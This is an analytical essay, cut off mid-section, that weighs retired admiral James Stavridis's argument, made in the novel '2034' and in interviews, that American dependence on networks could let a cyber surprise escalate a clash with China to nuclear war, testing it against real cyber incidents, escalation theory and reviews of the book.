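# James Stavridis on technological surprise, cyber vulnerability and escalation to nuclear war

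## Who James Stavridis is and what he argues

James Stavridis is a retired four-star admiral of the United States Navy who served as NATO's supreme allied commander in Europe from 2009 to 2013. Since leaving the service he has written a trilogy of novels about future wars with Elliot Ackerman, a former Marine officer. In the books and the interviews around them he warns that the United States, because it relies so heavily on computer networks, could stumble into a nuclear war with China. The warning comes apart into four claims:

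1. The American military, and American society with it, depends on digital networks such as satellite navigation and the undersea cables that carry the internet.
2. A capable adversary can disable those networks by surprise.
3. Leaders who cannot see what is happening misjudge the crisis they are in.
4. Their misjudgements lead, step by step, to the use of nuclear weapons.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, a military may depend on networks that nobody manages to break, and leaders can blunder into a war even when every sensor is working.

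Stavridis has made most of this argument in interviews as well as in fiction. In a 2024 episode of Audible's *In the Room with Peter Bergen*, he said that "blinding the elephant", a chapter title in the first novel, means cutting off a strong force's clear view of the battlefield. He also said that a miscalculation at sea could escalate to a nuclear exchange. He is least explicit about the third claim, that blindness leads to misjudgement. When Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine Noema, interviewed him about the first novel, Stavridis described miscalculation as a faulty understanding of how to control escalation, together with a failure to grasp what the other side wants. Leaders can make both mistakes while their screens and phones still work, so the link between blindness and misjudgement comes mostly from the plot.

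Stavridis's fourth claim concerns the ladder of escalation, the sequence of increasingly violent steps by which a clash can grow into nuclear war. As he described it to Coffee or Die Magazine, one side does something bad, the other responds by going a little further, and the pattern repeats. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets in a theatre of war, while strategic ones are meant for the enemy's homeland, either its cities or its nuclear forces. Stavridis places an exchange of strategic weapons at the top of the ladder, and he fears that a war that begins with "a kiloton here, a kiloton there" (a kiloton equals the blast of a thousand tons of TNT) will not stay small.

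Stavridis uses the labels "tactical" and "strategic" loosely. He calls the nuclear exchange in the first novel tactical, but according to the summary in Kirkus Reviews (2024), the bombs fall on San Diego, Galveston, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Judged by their targets, those strikes are strategic, regardless of warhead size. Nuclear command and control covers the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order or withhold a nuclear strike.

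His remedies also include "primitivization", his word for relearning how to operate without vulnerable electronics, for instance by using sextants and paper charts. Another is cyber deterrence, which means preventing cyberattacks by credibly threatening a response instead of relying on defences to stop them.

### What his career lets him judge

Stavridis spent 37 years in the Navy. He commanded the destroyer USS Barry from 1993 to 1995, Destroyer Squadron 21 in 1998 and the Enterprise Carrier Strike Group, an aircraft carrier with its escorts, from 2002 to 2004, according to U.S. European Command's *Admiral James G. Stavridis*, his official biography from his NATO years. Destroyer Squadron 21 is also the squadron that China sinks at the start of the first novel, as he pointed out in Tufts Now's *Could This Cause World War III?*. He worked ashore as a planner for the chairman of the Joint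 Chiefs of Staff and, by his own account, as a mid-level member of the National Security Council staff, which prepares decisions for the president. After retiring, he spent five years as dean of the Fletcher School, Tufts University's graduate school of international affairs. He joined the investment firm Carlyle in 2018 and is now its vice chairman, according to Carlyle's *James Stavridis*.

This background is good preparation for judging how warships behave at close quarters and how much their crews rely on electronics. It also gives weight to what he says about decisions in Washington, because he has worked in the offices where they are made and is close to a first-hand source. At a Carnegie Council event in 2021, he described a principle he calls "big doors swing on small hinges," in which a decision goes the other way because the person with the one fact that matters arrives late or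 isn't invited to the meeting.

Stavridis has less authority on other parts of the subject. His official biography lists deployments under his command to Haiti, Bosnia and the Persian Gulf, all far from the South China Sea. His NATO duties included cybersecurity, but a commander doesn't learn from overseeing networks whether a Chinese unit could shut down a fleet's communications. Nobody has direct experience of nuclear escalation, since no two nuclear powers have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. He has said that as NATO commander he lay awake over tactical nuclear weapons, which shows that a well-informed man took the danger seriously but not how likely it is.

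Stavridis is also limited in what he can disclose. He told Publishers Weekly in 2024 that he still advises the government and holds a high-level clearance, and that staying within classification limits was the hardest part of turning his career into fiction. He may therefore know of evidence that would strengthen his case, or of defences that would weaken it, which readers cannot check.

Stavridis also has a commercial interest in how worried people are about cyberattacks. Since October 2021 he has sat on the board of Fortinet, which sells network security products. The first novel had come out seven months earlier, so his argument did not come from the board seat.

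### Three novels by two authors

Of the three books, only "2034" (2021) follows all four claims from start to finish. It opens with a confrontation between American and Chinese ships in the South China Sea; attacks on American networks follow, and the war goes nuclear. In "2054" (2024), the death of a president pushes the United States towards civil war while several powers race for a decisive advance in artificial intelligence. "2084" (2026) is about climate. The United States and China, now allies, fight a group of equatorial nations, the Reparationists, who demand redress for the warming that has made their lands unlivable, according to Publishers Weekly's review, *2084* (2026).

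Stavridis traces the plan to the mid-2010s, when he identified three problems for the century: relations between the United States and China, cybersecurity together with artificial intelligence, and climate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How an admiral and a war vet-turned-novelist teamed up* (2021), he took the idea for the first book to his editor at Penguin Press, Scott Moyers, in the autumn of 2018, and Moyers told him that he was no novelist but that Moyers knew one, Ackerman. Ackerman had served five tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, and one of his four earlier novels had been a finalist for the National Book Award. Early drafts set the war as late as the 2050s, but the two men kept moving the date closer as they wrote.

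Stavridis and Ackerman met regularly to work out the story. Stavridis then outlined each chapter, Ackerman wrote the first draft, and they passed it back and forth until it had a single voice. Stavridis supplied most of the strategic scenario and Ackerman most of the characters' inner lives. So the course of the war in "2034" is fair evidence of what Stavridis thinks could happen, but the characters' reflections on it are much weaker evidence of his views.

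At the Carnegie Council event, someone asked Ackerman whether a character who blames the American military's "cult of technology" was speaking for him and Stavridis. Ackerman agreed that they had wanted overreliance on technology to be a theme of the book. But he said that lots of characters say many things, and that neither he nor Stavridis was trying to tell readers what to think.

The interviews show why the views of the novel's characters should not be assumed to be Stavridis's own. In Connecticut Public's *Years Of Military Service Helped Inform '2034'* (2021), a transcript of an NPR broadcast, the host put two lines from the novel to him. The first was an American admiral's remark that the way to defeat technology is with no technology. Stavridis agreed and explained primitivization. The second was the Chinese admiral Lin Bao's thought that America will bring about its own end from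 within. Stavridis said that many people in the world believe this but that he does not, although Lin Bao is the character he feels closest to.

### Why he chose fiction

Stavridis calls the books cautionary fiction, novels that imagine a disaster so that people will avoid it. He took the idea from Cold War fiction. In "The Bedford Incident", a 1963 novel by Mark Rascovich, an American destroyer pursues a Soviet submarine in the North Atlantic until they nearly start a nuclear war. "The Third World War", by the retired British general Sir John Hackett, describes a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc in 1985. In Stanley Kubrick's satirical film "Dr. Strangelove", a deranged American officer sends bombers against the Soviet Union and his superiors cannot call them all back. Stavridis loved "The Bedford Incident" but found its focus on a single ship almost claustrophobic, and he wanted a similar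 story on a larger scale.

He also thinks such works did some good, and told Audible that literature helped the two superpowers avoid the war. Ackerman added that both sides had done the work of imagining it. This is hard to test because the memory of Hiroshima, the results of weapons tests and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis also restrained Cold War leaders, and nobody can separate a novel's influence from these other effects. A cautionary tale is also safe from refutation, because its author can credit the warning if the war never comes and claim to have been right if it does.

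Stavridis also had a plainer reason for choosing fiction, which was to reach more readers. Had he written a detailed factual book about a war with China, he joked, "117 people would have read it". Bergen thought this too modest, given that a TED talk by Stavridis had drawn more than 700,000 viewers. By 2024 Stavridis said that "2034" had sold hundreds of thousands of copies. He also says that fiction freed him from the "straitjacket of fact", but that freedom limits the novels' use as analysis. A novelist can decide that the cyberattack works, and only has to make each step towards war believable, without defending its likelihood as an analyst would have to.

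Stavridis told the Carnegie Council that "2034" is not a prediction, or at least that he hopes it isn't. That is truer of the plot than of the premises. In the same talk he called it inarguable that trends were driving the United States towards war with China within ten to fifteen years, and he agreed with NPR that by 2034 America would no longer have clear military superiority. Both are forecasts that events can prove wrong. It seems fair to judge them by the standard he gave Publishers Weekly, that the strategic themes of such a book have to hold up, while readers will forgive mistakes in details such as the one-term Pence presidency mentioned in "2034".

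### Black elephants and failures of imagination

The choice of fiction rests on a theory of why disasters surprise people, which Ackerman usually states most fully. He says that Pearl Harbor, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the coronavirus pandemic were all failures of imagination, and that imagining catastrophes has therefore become a matter of national security. Stavridis has said the same of September 11, arguing that Americans could not conceive of a low-tech group of terrorists bringing down the twin towers.

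Stavridis also uses the idea of a "black elephant", a play on "black swan", Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for an event outside all previous experience. According to World Wide Words, a site on the English language, Europeans assumed all swans were white until a Dutch explorer found black ones in Australia in the seventeenth century. *Black elephants* (Crease, 2015) explains the term as a cross between a black swan and the elephant in the room. It means a large danger that people could see all along but ignored. Stavridis counts both pandemics and massive cyberattacks as black elephants. The distinction matters because nobody can fairly blame a government for missing a true black swan.

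The term "black elephant" is older than Stavridis's use of it. The earliest example in Word Spy's *black elephant* dates from 2009 and credits Lloyd Davis, and by 2015 someone had applied the term to cybersecurity. Vinay Gupta, whose 2009 definition appears in Postnormal Times' *Black Elephant*, added that when the event finally happens, people try to pass it off as a black swan. The definitions disagree about likelihood. Gupta calls the event extremely likely, while Word Spy calls it unlikely but significant. Stavridis uses the term for a danger that is visible. Experts' long-standing warnings of a crippling cyberattack show that the danger is visible, but they don't establish how probable it is.

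The two ideas are hard to reconcile. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, divides surprises into those nobody had imagined, such as September 11, and those people had thought possible but discounted as very unlikely, such as the pandemic. If that is right, the pandemic was not a failure of imagination, because health planners had imagined it. The willingness to act was missing, and more imagination would do little to supply it. The 2009 passage in Word Spy suggests one reason: a government will not admit to a danger if doing so would force hard choices before an election.

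Perhaps the best reply is that people can know of a danger from reports and still not feel it. Ackerman argues roughly this when he says stories stay with readers in a way that editorials and policy books don't. The novels would then draw attention to a threat that specialists already understand, which is a humbler and probably more realistic aim than discovering a new one. The cyber threat from China is one such threat. Ferren, Segal and Doshi judged in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the United States still has neither the defences nor the credible deterrent to meet it, more than five years after "2034" entered the bestseller lists.

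## How dependence on networks leaves a military open to surprise

The novel "2034" dramatizes the first two steps of Stavridis's argument, dependence and surprise, in a series of five attacks that together blind a military dependent on its networks. Some of the attacks have close counterparts in recent wars, but at least one has none.

### The five attacks in "2034"

In Ackerman and Stavridis's *2034*, the first surprise falls on three American destroyers patrolling twelve nautical miles off Mischief Reef in the Spratly Islands to contest China's claim to those waters. Their commodore, Sarah Hunt, investigates a trawler in distress, which turns out to be bait. Chan (2021) writes in the review *2034* that she loses contact with her other ships just as the Chinese navy engages them. American University's *Book Review of 2034* adds that commanders have to fall back on manual navigation and weapons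 control.

The nearest real case is the attack on the satellite operator Viasat on 24 February 2022. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of the company's modems, some of which served Ukraine's forces. The target was a commercial service on land, though, and nobody has publicly shown that a hacker can cut off a warship's communications in combat. A destroyer also carries several kinds of radio that work independently.

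Meanwhile Major Chris Mitchell is flying an F-35 fighter along the edge of Iran's airspace to test a stealth device. He has switched off the autopilot to enjoy flying by hand when the controls stop responding and the jet carries him to an Iranian airfield. Iran claimed a similar feat in 2011, when it displayed a captured American RQ-170 drone and an Iranian engineer said that false GPS signals had brought it down. American officials blamed a malfunction. Researchers at the University of Texas diverted a small drone with false signals in 2012, but neither aircraft had a pilot on board who could resist. The novel hints at how Mitchell's jet could have been compromised. Before the flight, he catches two civilian contractors tampering with it, and the ship has no record of them. The captain clears them, but sabotage by someone with access to the aircraft would be easier to believe than a takeover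 from the ground.

A blackout follows, though accounts differ on where. The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* (2021) describes a hack of the White House's secure communications and a blackout of Washington, while Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that China blacks out the entire East Coast. Either way, the people managing the crisis can't trust their own phones and computers. Hackers have cut power before. In December 2015 they left about 225,000 Ukrainian customers without electricity for up to six hours, and a year later they cut off part of Kyiv's supply for about an hour. Crews restored the power largely by hand.

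An attack on the East Coast would be a far bigger task. But large systems can fail all at once even without an attack. In 2003 a software fault in an Ohio utility's alarm system helped a local power failure spread to some 50 million people. The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) counts at least eight American systems that failed between November 12 and 17, 2026. A latent software bug contributed to one of the failures, at Microsoft 365, and a flood of network traffic through aging equipment led to a nationwide halt to departing flights. Such accidents are evidence that these systems are fragile, but they don't show that an attacker could cause the same failure at a chosen time.

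The hidden fleet is the hardest of the five to believe. China uses what The Strategist lists as cyber cloaking, stealth materials and satellite spoofing to keep its ships virtually invisible for long periods, so the Americans have no precise coordinates to aim at while China takes Taiwan. Real ships do falsify their positions, and in June 2021 someone faked the broadcast track of a British destroyer so that it appeared to approach the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed it in port at Odesa. But navies hunt enemy warships with radar and camera satellites, patrol aircraft, submarines and receivers that pick up radio emissions, rather than by the positions those ships broadcast, and China would have to fool all of these for weeks.

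Lastly, Russia blows up internet cables on the floor of the Barents Sea. Consequence Forum's *2034* says that the cables' electromagnetism attracts a school of sharks, and that Russia can deny the mission because sharks can chew through cables. The reviews' accounts of the damage range from a drastic slowing of the internet in The Strategist to a national power cut, closed airports and a stock market panic in Chan. The worst versions are less plausible because the main Atlantic cables run far south of the Barents Sea, so the plot needs Arctic cables to have taken over much of the traffic by 2034. American power stations also don't need a cable to Europe to keep running.

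### Forty billion devices and a few hundred cables

Stavridis also made this case outside the novel, telling the Carnegie Council in 2021 that there were probably 40 billion connected devices, each a separate pathway to everything else on the internet. The research firm IoT Analytics put the number at roughly 12 billion that year and 21 billion in 2025, and expects about 40 billion around 2030. His number was too high when he gave it, though it may become accurate before the year in which the novel is set. His claim that each device is a pathway to everything else is weaker, because the military keeps its classified networks separate from the public internet, so hacking a thermostat would not give an attacker access to a destroyer's missiles.

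Stavridis told Gardels in *War With China Over Taiwan Is Not A Fictional Worry* that "only several hundred" undersea cables essentially carry the internet, and by 2024 he was saying about 350. TeleGeography, which maps the cables, listed around 600 in 2025, including planned ones. He is right that cables, not satellites, carry nearly all data between continents. But the number of cables is a poor guide to how much damage a cut would do. Fishing gear, anchors and other causes already produce 150 to 200 faults a year, and most users never notice because the traffic takes another route.

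Cutting undersea cables does more harm where data has few other routes. In February 2023 ships severed both cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands, and about 14,000 residents had barely usable internet for some fifty days. But Finland and Estonia stayed online when a tanker's anchor broke a power cable and several data cables in the Gulf of Finland on Christmas Day 2024. The United States is much more like Finland than Matsu, because it has cable landing points on two oceans and most of the services Americans use run on computers inside the country. Its bases on Pacific islands are more exposed. Unlike a stray anchor, a navy could also cut dozens of cables in one night, and the outage would last much longer because repair ships are scarce.

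His third claim is that the United States is improving but is not ready. He told Gardels that America still had a slight edge over China in offensive cyber technology but was losing it fast. In Seck (2021), *In '2034,' an Admiral and a Marine Combat Veteran Imagine the Next World War*, he said that some preparation was under way but that the shortfalls worried him deeply. As recent warnings, he cited the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies reached federal agencies through a software update, and an attack on a Florida water supply. The SolarWinds example holds up well, but the Florida attack may never have happened. The FBI could not confirm an intrusion, and the town's former manager later said an employee had probably caused the trouble by mistake.

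### Why an effective force makes a tempting target

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist, gave a careful version of this argument in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. She calls it the capability/vulnerability paradox. Networks let a force see farther and shoot more accurately, so it comes to rely on them and lets its older methods lapse. Losing the network then weakens it more than the same loss would weaken a less modern force. An enemy gains most by attacking the network before the force can use it. Knowing this, the force's commanders have a reason to strike before they lose their advantage.

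Stavridis and Schneider agree that dependence on networks makes a military vulnerable. Chan finds the same weakness in the novel, where the digital parts that make weapons efficient become a lethal liability. Schneider argues that dependence can also help cause a war, because it gives an advantage to whoever moves first, whereas Stavridis mostly treats it as the reason a war that starts by accident goes badly. In her account, the temptation to move first is strong only if the force depends heavily on the network and the network is easy to damage, so a commander can reduce that temptation by protecting the network or relying on it less.

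GPS jamming in Ukraine illustrates the first half of the paradox. The American Excalibur artillery shell uses satellite signals to land within a few metres of its target. According to Ukrainian assessments that *The Washington Post* obtained in 2024, Russian jamming pushed its success rate below ten per cent, and Ukraine stopped using it. Unguided shells are less accurate when there is no jamming, but jamming does not affect them. GPS interference has also disrupted civilian flights. In the spring of 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, in Estonia, for a month because landings there relied on GPS and interference had forced planes to turn back. It resumed them once the airport had an approach that worked without satellites.

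The paradox applies to China as well. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a Chinese military that has spent decades on "informatization", the building of information systems into everything it does, and is now adding artificial intelligence. If that succeeds, by 2034 China will also have a military that depends on networks it must protect. The novel reflects this vulnerability near the end, when India uses the same cyber and stealth methods against China and sinks its flagship carrier.

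### Chinese hackers in American infrastructure

The best evidence that China is preparing to exploit American dependence is a hacking campaign that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon. In May 2023 the American government's cybersecurity agency warned that Chinese state hackers had entered communications, utility and transport networks in the United States and Guam, the Pacific island from which American forces would operate in a war over Taiwan. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the hackers had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The targets had little intelligence value, and the agencies concluded that China wanted to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denies any involvement. A separate group, Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone companies, which did hold valuable intelligence.

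The Volt Typhoon hackers are still active. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports findings from Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen. The group reaches its targets through chains of hijacked home routers and other devices. It can build a new chain in under two minutes, uses it for about four hours on average and then cleans up. It has relied on this method more since the FBI broke up an earlier network of hijacked devices in early 2024. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors and organisations in water, energy, rail and aviation. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say Energy Department facilities were also affected.

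These findings partly support Stavridis's remark about devices. A home router doesn't give an attacker access to anything important by itself, but it can help them hide while they break into a power company. The compromised products include some from Fortinet, where Stavridis sits on the board.

Government action has not ended the problem. Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, describes the August 2026 takedown of a years-long campaign that also ran through hijacked devices. Black Lotus Labs' lead researcher told Kapko that Volt Typhoon's method is hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down".

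This evidence shows that Chinese hackers have gained access and been very patient, but not that China could black out the East Coast. A hacker in a utility's office computers still has to reach the separate systems that run the machinery, learn how they work and make them fail in a way that engineers can't quickly undo. Volt Typhoon has caused no publicly known outage. Statecraft & Strategy therefore goes beyond the evidence when it calls China capable of "strategic-level cyber effects". The evidence better supports its claim that China is positioning itself for a conflict.

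### How much cyberattacks can do in war

The security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer has given the strongest reason to doubt the plot of "2034". In a 2021 article in *International Security*, he argued that hackers face a "subversive trilemma" in which improving speed, intensity or control usually worsens the other two. An operation that does heavy damage takes a long time to prepare. If the hackers hurry, they are more likely to be caught or to achieve little. If they let their software spread by itself to do more harm, they lose control of where it goes.

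He tested the idea on Russia's operations against Ukraine. The two blackouts took a long time to prepare and lasted a few hours. In 2017, Russia released malicious software called NotPetya through a Ukrainian accounting program. It did far more harm, about $10 billion by an American estimate, but it spread around the world and hit Russian companies too. The full invasion in 2022 mostly fits the pattern. The Viasat attack succeeded, but Ukraine's army kept communicating by other means and soon had Starlink satellite terminals. Missiles and drones have since done much more damage to Ukraine's power grid than hackers have.

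China's opening attack in the novel is sudden, overwhelming and exact, so it escapes the trilemma entirely, and the book never explains how. Two reviews in the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs* complain of this. Conaway (2021), in the review *2034*, calls the technology "just a plot device", and Woodson, in *Book Review*, calls it "cyber magic". American University finds seamless entry into American military networks far-fetched, and objects equally to the idea that Washington could not hit back in kind. The second objection is hard to answer, because Stavridis himself credited America with the edge in 2021. The plot can't count as evidence for his second claim, since the book leaves unexplained what that claim asserts.

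Stavridis's supporters can reasonably reply that his argument needs much less than the novel supplies. Speed matters most to an attacker who has to react to events. In "2034" China sets the trap and picks the hour, so needing years to prepare is little disadvantage, provided it can maintain its access in the meantime. Volt Typhoon puts considerable effort into maintaining such access. The outage can also be brief, since losing communications for even twenty minutes matters to a ship when torpedoes are in the water.

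There is also evidence that the targets are easier to attack than the sceptics assume. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that testers had found critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. One pair of testers got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. In December 2023 hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, for days, almost two years into a war in which such attacks were widely expected. An attacker may not need to reach the machinery to stop it. When criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's business computers in May 2021, the company itself shut down the pipeline, which carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel.

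Nagl (2021), in the review *2034*, called the book's premise plausible with the Colonial hack in mind, but doubted that American defences were as open to surprise as the plot requires. That seems about right. Hacking, jamming and cut cables could realistically leave a military partly blind in the first hours of a war, but no known operation has come close to blinding one completely for weeks.

### Fighting without the network

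Stavridis's military remedies suit this smaller danger fairly well. He told Audible that the armed forces should harden their sensors and build spare systems, including satellites that wait in orbit until someone turns them on and "black cables" that nobody knows about. The secret cables are a doubtful idea, because charts mark cables largely so that ships will avoid anchoring on them, and a cable-laying ship is easy to follow. He had also told Gardels that cables are very difficult to harden against a major power with nuclear submarines, so he would rather deter such an attack. More repair ships might be a better answer. The United States has paid since 2021 to keep two on call.

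Primitivization goes further by preparing for the spares to fail too. In 2021 Stavridis told Connecticut Public that the Navy was becoming "extremely adept again" with sextants and paper charts. The Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation, the art of fixing a ship's position from the sun and stars, in 2006 and brought it back in 2015. "Extremely adept" seems an overstatement, since officers study the skill briefly in class and then rarely need it. The Navy has also gone back to simpler equipment for other reasons. After confusion over touch-screen controls contributed to the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, in which ten sailors died, it decided to refit ships of that class with mechanical throttles.

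By 2024 Stavridis was complaining that the services were hardening their systems but spending too little time preparing to fight without them. He proposed a yearly exercise called "blinding the elephant", in which commanders may not turn on GPS. The services already do parts of this. In January 2020 a Navy carrier group jammed GPS during training off the southeastern coast, and the aviation authorities had to warn pilots across several states that their navigation might fail. Ordering crews to leave GPS off, as he suggests, would avoid disrupting airlines, but crews would not get practice with the harder problem of a receiver that seems to work and gives the wrong position.

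Working without networks has other drawbacks. A good sextant fix is accurate to a mile or two, against a few metres for GPS, and needs a clear sky and a visible horizon. That is enough to keep a destroyer off a reef but not to guide a missile. Ships that stop sharing radar pictures see only what their own sensors reach, so they must get closer to the enemy to shoot. Stavridis also suggests bringing old ships out of mothballs, but those need crews and spare parts. Training on old methods leaves less time to train on new ones. Ackerman thinks forces will have to switch quickly between high and low technology, which means paying for both. In the novel, Hunt strips a squadron of its electronics and sends it to "fight blind" against a Chinese ship. The squadron's commander objects, and Consequence Forum calls the objections understandable.

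## How a surprise at sea could lead to nuclear war

In "2034", only a few months pass between the first torpedo and the destruction of Shanghai, and at almost every step someone passes up a chance to stop the escalation.

### From a trawler to Shanghai

The Americans at first treat their patrol as routine. In Air Force Times' *Book excerpt* (2021), Commodore Hunt thinks of China as a neighbour who keeps moving his fence onto other people's land, and of her own mission as driving donuts in his yard. The Chinese officials in the novel see decades of American trespass. When Hunt's crew finds secret equipment on the burning trawler, the Americans keep the boat. China then offers to exchange Mitchell, the F-35 pilot held in Iran, for the trawler. This is the easiest way out of the crisis in the book, but the talks fail. Woodson notes that the Americans could hardly have complied, since China had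 cut off the ships that held the trawler. He also thinks China's response is absurdly large, because Soviet pilots defected to the West in advanced aircraft several times and nobody started shooting over it.

China sinks two of the three destroyers. The United States responds by sending in its fleet and loses 37 of 40 ships, including two aircraft carriers, according to Caleb Nelson in another review for the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs*. The Americans wrongly assume that more ships will succeed where three failed, even though they all share the weakness that silenced the first three. The navy could have stayed out of range until its engineers understood what had happened. Lynch and Morrison (2022), in *The War We Dread*, complain that the novel's commanders ignore the problem.

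China's leaders make a different mistake. They consider Americans predictable and seem to expect the US Navy to leave Taiwan to them once it is beaten. Rubin writes in *An admiral and a novelist want you to imagine a nuclear war* that they underestimate what their cyber weapons will set off. According to American University, they do not foresee a nuclear response.

The president is also under pressure at home. While Mitchell, whose call sign is Wedge, is a prisoner, "Free Wedge" trends on every social media platform. Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that the campaign pushes her into a more hawkish position than she would have taken on her own, and that factions in the White House want her to take it. An audience member recalled the narrator's remark that her greatest weakness is her fear of appearing weak. Ackerman compared this to Kennedy's fear of looking weak, which Ackerman blamed for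 miscalculations in Vietnam. Stavridis compared the hashtag to "Remember the Maine!", the slogan that helped lead the United States into war with Spain in 1898 after the battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour. A Navy study in 1976 concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship.

Then Russia cuts the cables and Chinese ships close in on Taiwan. The president has lost most of her Pacific fleet and cannot answer with a cyberattack, so she authorises a tactical nuclear weapon. Hunt's forces drop a 150-kiloton bomb, about ten times the size of the one that destroyed Hiroshima, on Zhanjiang, the headquarters of China's navy in the South China Sea. Tufts Now puts the dead at 7 million and Nelson at 10 million. Both figures are far too high for one bomb, since only about 7 million people live in the whole prefecture. But even with a realistic toll, Beijing would see the strike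 as the destruction of a city, whatever Washington meant by "tactical". The way to stop the escalation at this point is through India, where Sandy Chowdhury, a White House aide, has an uncle high in the government. But in the *Asian Review of Books*' account of the plot, Chowdhury flies to see his uncle only after the bombs have fallen.

China replies by destroying San Diego and Galveston. American University explains the strikes as an attempt to deter the Americans from closing in on Taiwan, but they have the opposite effect. China could have hit a military target far from the American mainland, or not struck back at all. The American president orders strikes on three Chinese cities. India, which has decided to stop the war by force, sinks a Chinese carrier and shoots down most of the American bombers. Washington tries to call the mission off, but Mitchell, by now free, is flying an old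 F/A-18 Hornet that doesn't depend on a network. That makes the plane hard to hack, but it may also make it just as hard to recall. Mitchell gets through to Shanghai and kills more than 30 million people.

### Accident, 1914 and Taiwan

Stavridis thinks a war between America and China is more likely to start by accident than by design. He told Audible in 2024 that neither country would try to start a war for global dominance before 2034. He worries instead about a miscalculation in the South China Sea involving an American destroyer, a Chinese military aircraft or a merchant ship. He compares this to 1914, when one assassination led to a war that ended four empires. The countries involved traded heavily with one another and their royal families were related, but he says they "sleepwalked" into war anyway. He concludes that trade between America and China will help keep the peace but cannot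 guarantee it.

His novel is an odd illustration of this, because China uses the trawler as bait. The war begins on purpose, and only its nuclear phase is unintended. That may be closer to what happened in 1914 than sleepwalking is. Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia, and Germany backed it knowing that Russia might join in, so many historians think their leaders gambled on a small war and got a large one. If they are right, an accident at sea is less dangerous than a deliberate provocation by a government that thinks it can control what follows.

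He also told NPR that "almost any time" a rising power challenges an established one, war follows. He seems to have in mind Graham Allison's *Destined for War*, which he recommends. Allison counted sixteen such rivalries over five hundred years and found that twelve ended in war. The two that began after 1945, one of them the Cold War, stayed peaceful, which suggests that nuclear weapons may have made such wars less likely.

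Stavridis has changed his mind about Taiwan, or at least his emphasis. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that China might move against the island within six years. Stavridis endorsed the warning repeatedly that spring. In GZERO Media's *How a US-China war could happen*, he named Taiwan as the most likely place for a major clash and said he shared Davidson's view. When Gardels asked whether China, if it thought the balance favoured it, should logically strike before the West built up its defences, Stavridis said that was Davidson's line of thought and that he agreed with it.

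By 2024 he told Audible that an invasion was "unlikely for a variety of reasons", without listing them. In the same conversation he said that a China in economic trouble would be more dangerous than a rising one, because autocrats look for enemies abroad when people are unhappy at home. That is a reason to worry more about Taiwan, so his change of view is hard to explain from what he has said. Davidson's six years end in March 2027, and China has not invaded.

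The best real test of the accident theory is a collision that Stavridis discussed in his Audible interview with Bergen. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter made its third close pass at an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea and hit it. The fighter broke up and its pilot died. The American crew of 24 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where soldiers ordered them off the plane at gunpoint. President Jiang Zemin insisted that the United States accept full responsibility, and President George W. Bush demanded the plane back.

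China released the crew after eleven days. In return it got a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission, but did not apologise for the flight. Each government could present that to its own public as a success. China returned the plane, disassembled, in July.

The crisis had most of what Stavridis fears: a death, American captives, angry publics and Chinese officials who were slow to return calls. It still did not escalate at all, though he is fair to say it "could have moved very differently and very dangerously". It helped that nobody had fired a weapon and that neither side had to decide anything within the hour. A clash that drowned hundreds of sailors would be much harder to settle with a carefully worded letter.

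### Why a small nuclear weapon might not stay small

When Tufts Now asked whether something like the strike on Zhanjiang could happen, Stavridis said, "Oh, yes, absolutely." He said American first use was not at all unrealistic, and he expected China to respond with a nuclear weapon of its own and the United States to respond to that. He explained his reasoning more fully in the GZERO interview. He said Cold War plans always included tactical nuclear weapons, so using one is not unthinkable to the officers who write such plans. A side that finds itself "over-matched" might use one at sea, where few civilians would die, hoping the shock would limit the fighting.

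At a June 2021 seminar run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Stavridis said he found it "very difficult to see" how America could use a tactical nuclear weapon and avoid a strategic one. The main reason to believe him is that there is no obvious place to stop after the first explosion. The side that was hit sees the damage but can't see that the attacker meant to be restrained. In Proud Prophet, an American war game held in 1983, the players tried limited nuclear strikes and ended in an all-out exchange that would have killed half a billion people, according to the political scientist Paul Bracken.

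At the end of the novel, however, the exchange stops when China loses its largest city and does not retaliate. Chan asks why it doesn't hit Los Angeles or New York. Conaway calls this the least realistic part of the book, joking that a nuclear war cannot be controlled "except apparently by a stern talking-to from India". Lynch and Morrison take the ending more seriously and think it shows that a limited nuclear war might be possible. They find this a relief but also a worry, because leaders who believe in limited nuclear war will be readier to start one. Stavridis surely did not intend that lesson. The interviews are a better guide to what he thinks, and they are much gloomier than the plot.

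### Two ways from a cyberattack to a nuclear strike

A cyberattack could contribute to nuclear use in two ways. In one, leaders lose their communications and misjudge what is going on. Something like this happened in the Gulf of Tonkin, which Ackerman mentioned to Seck as a model for the novel's opening. In August 1964 the crews of two American destroyers misread sensors that were working and reported a night attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats that almost certainly never took place. President Johnson ordered air strikes, and within days Congress authorised him to use force.

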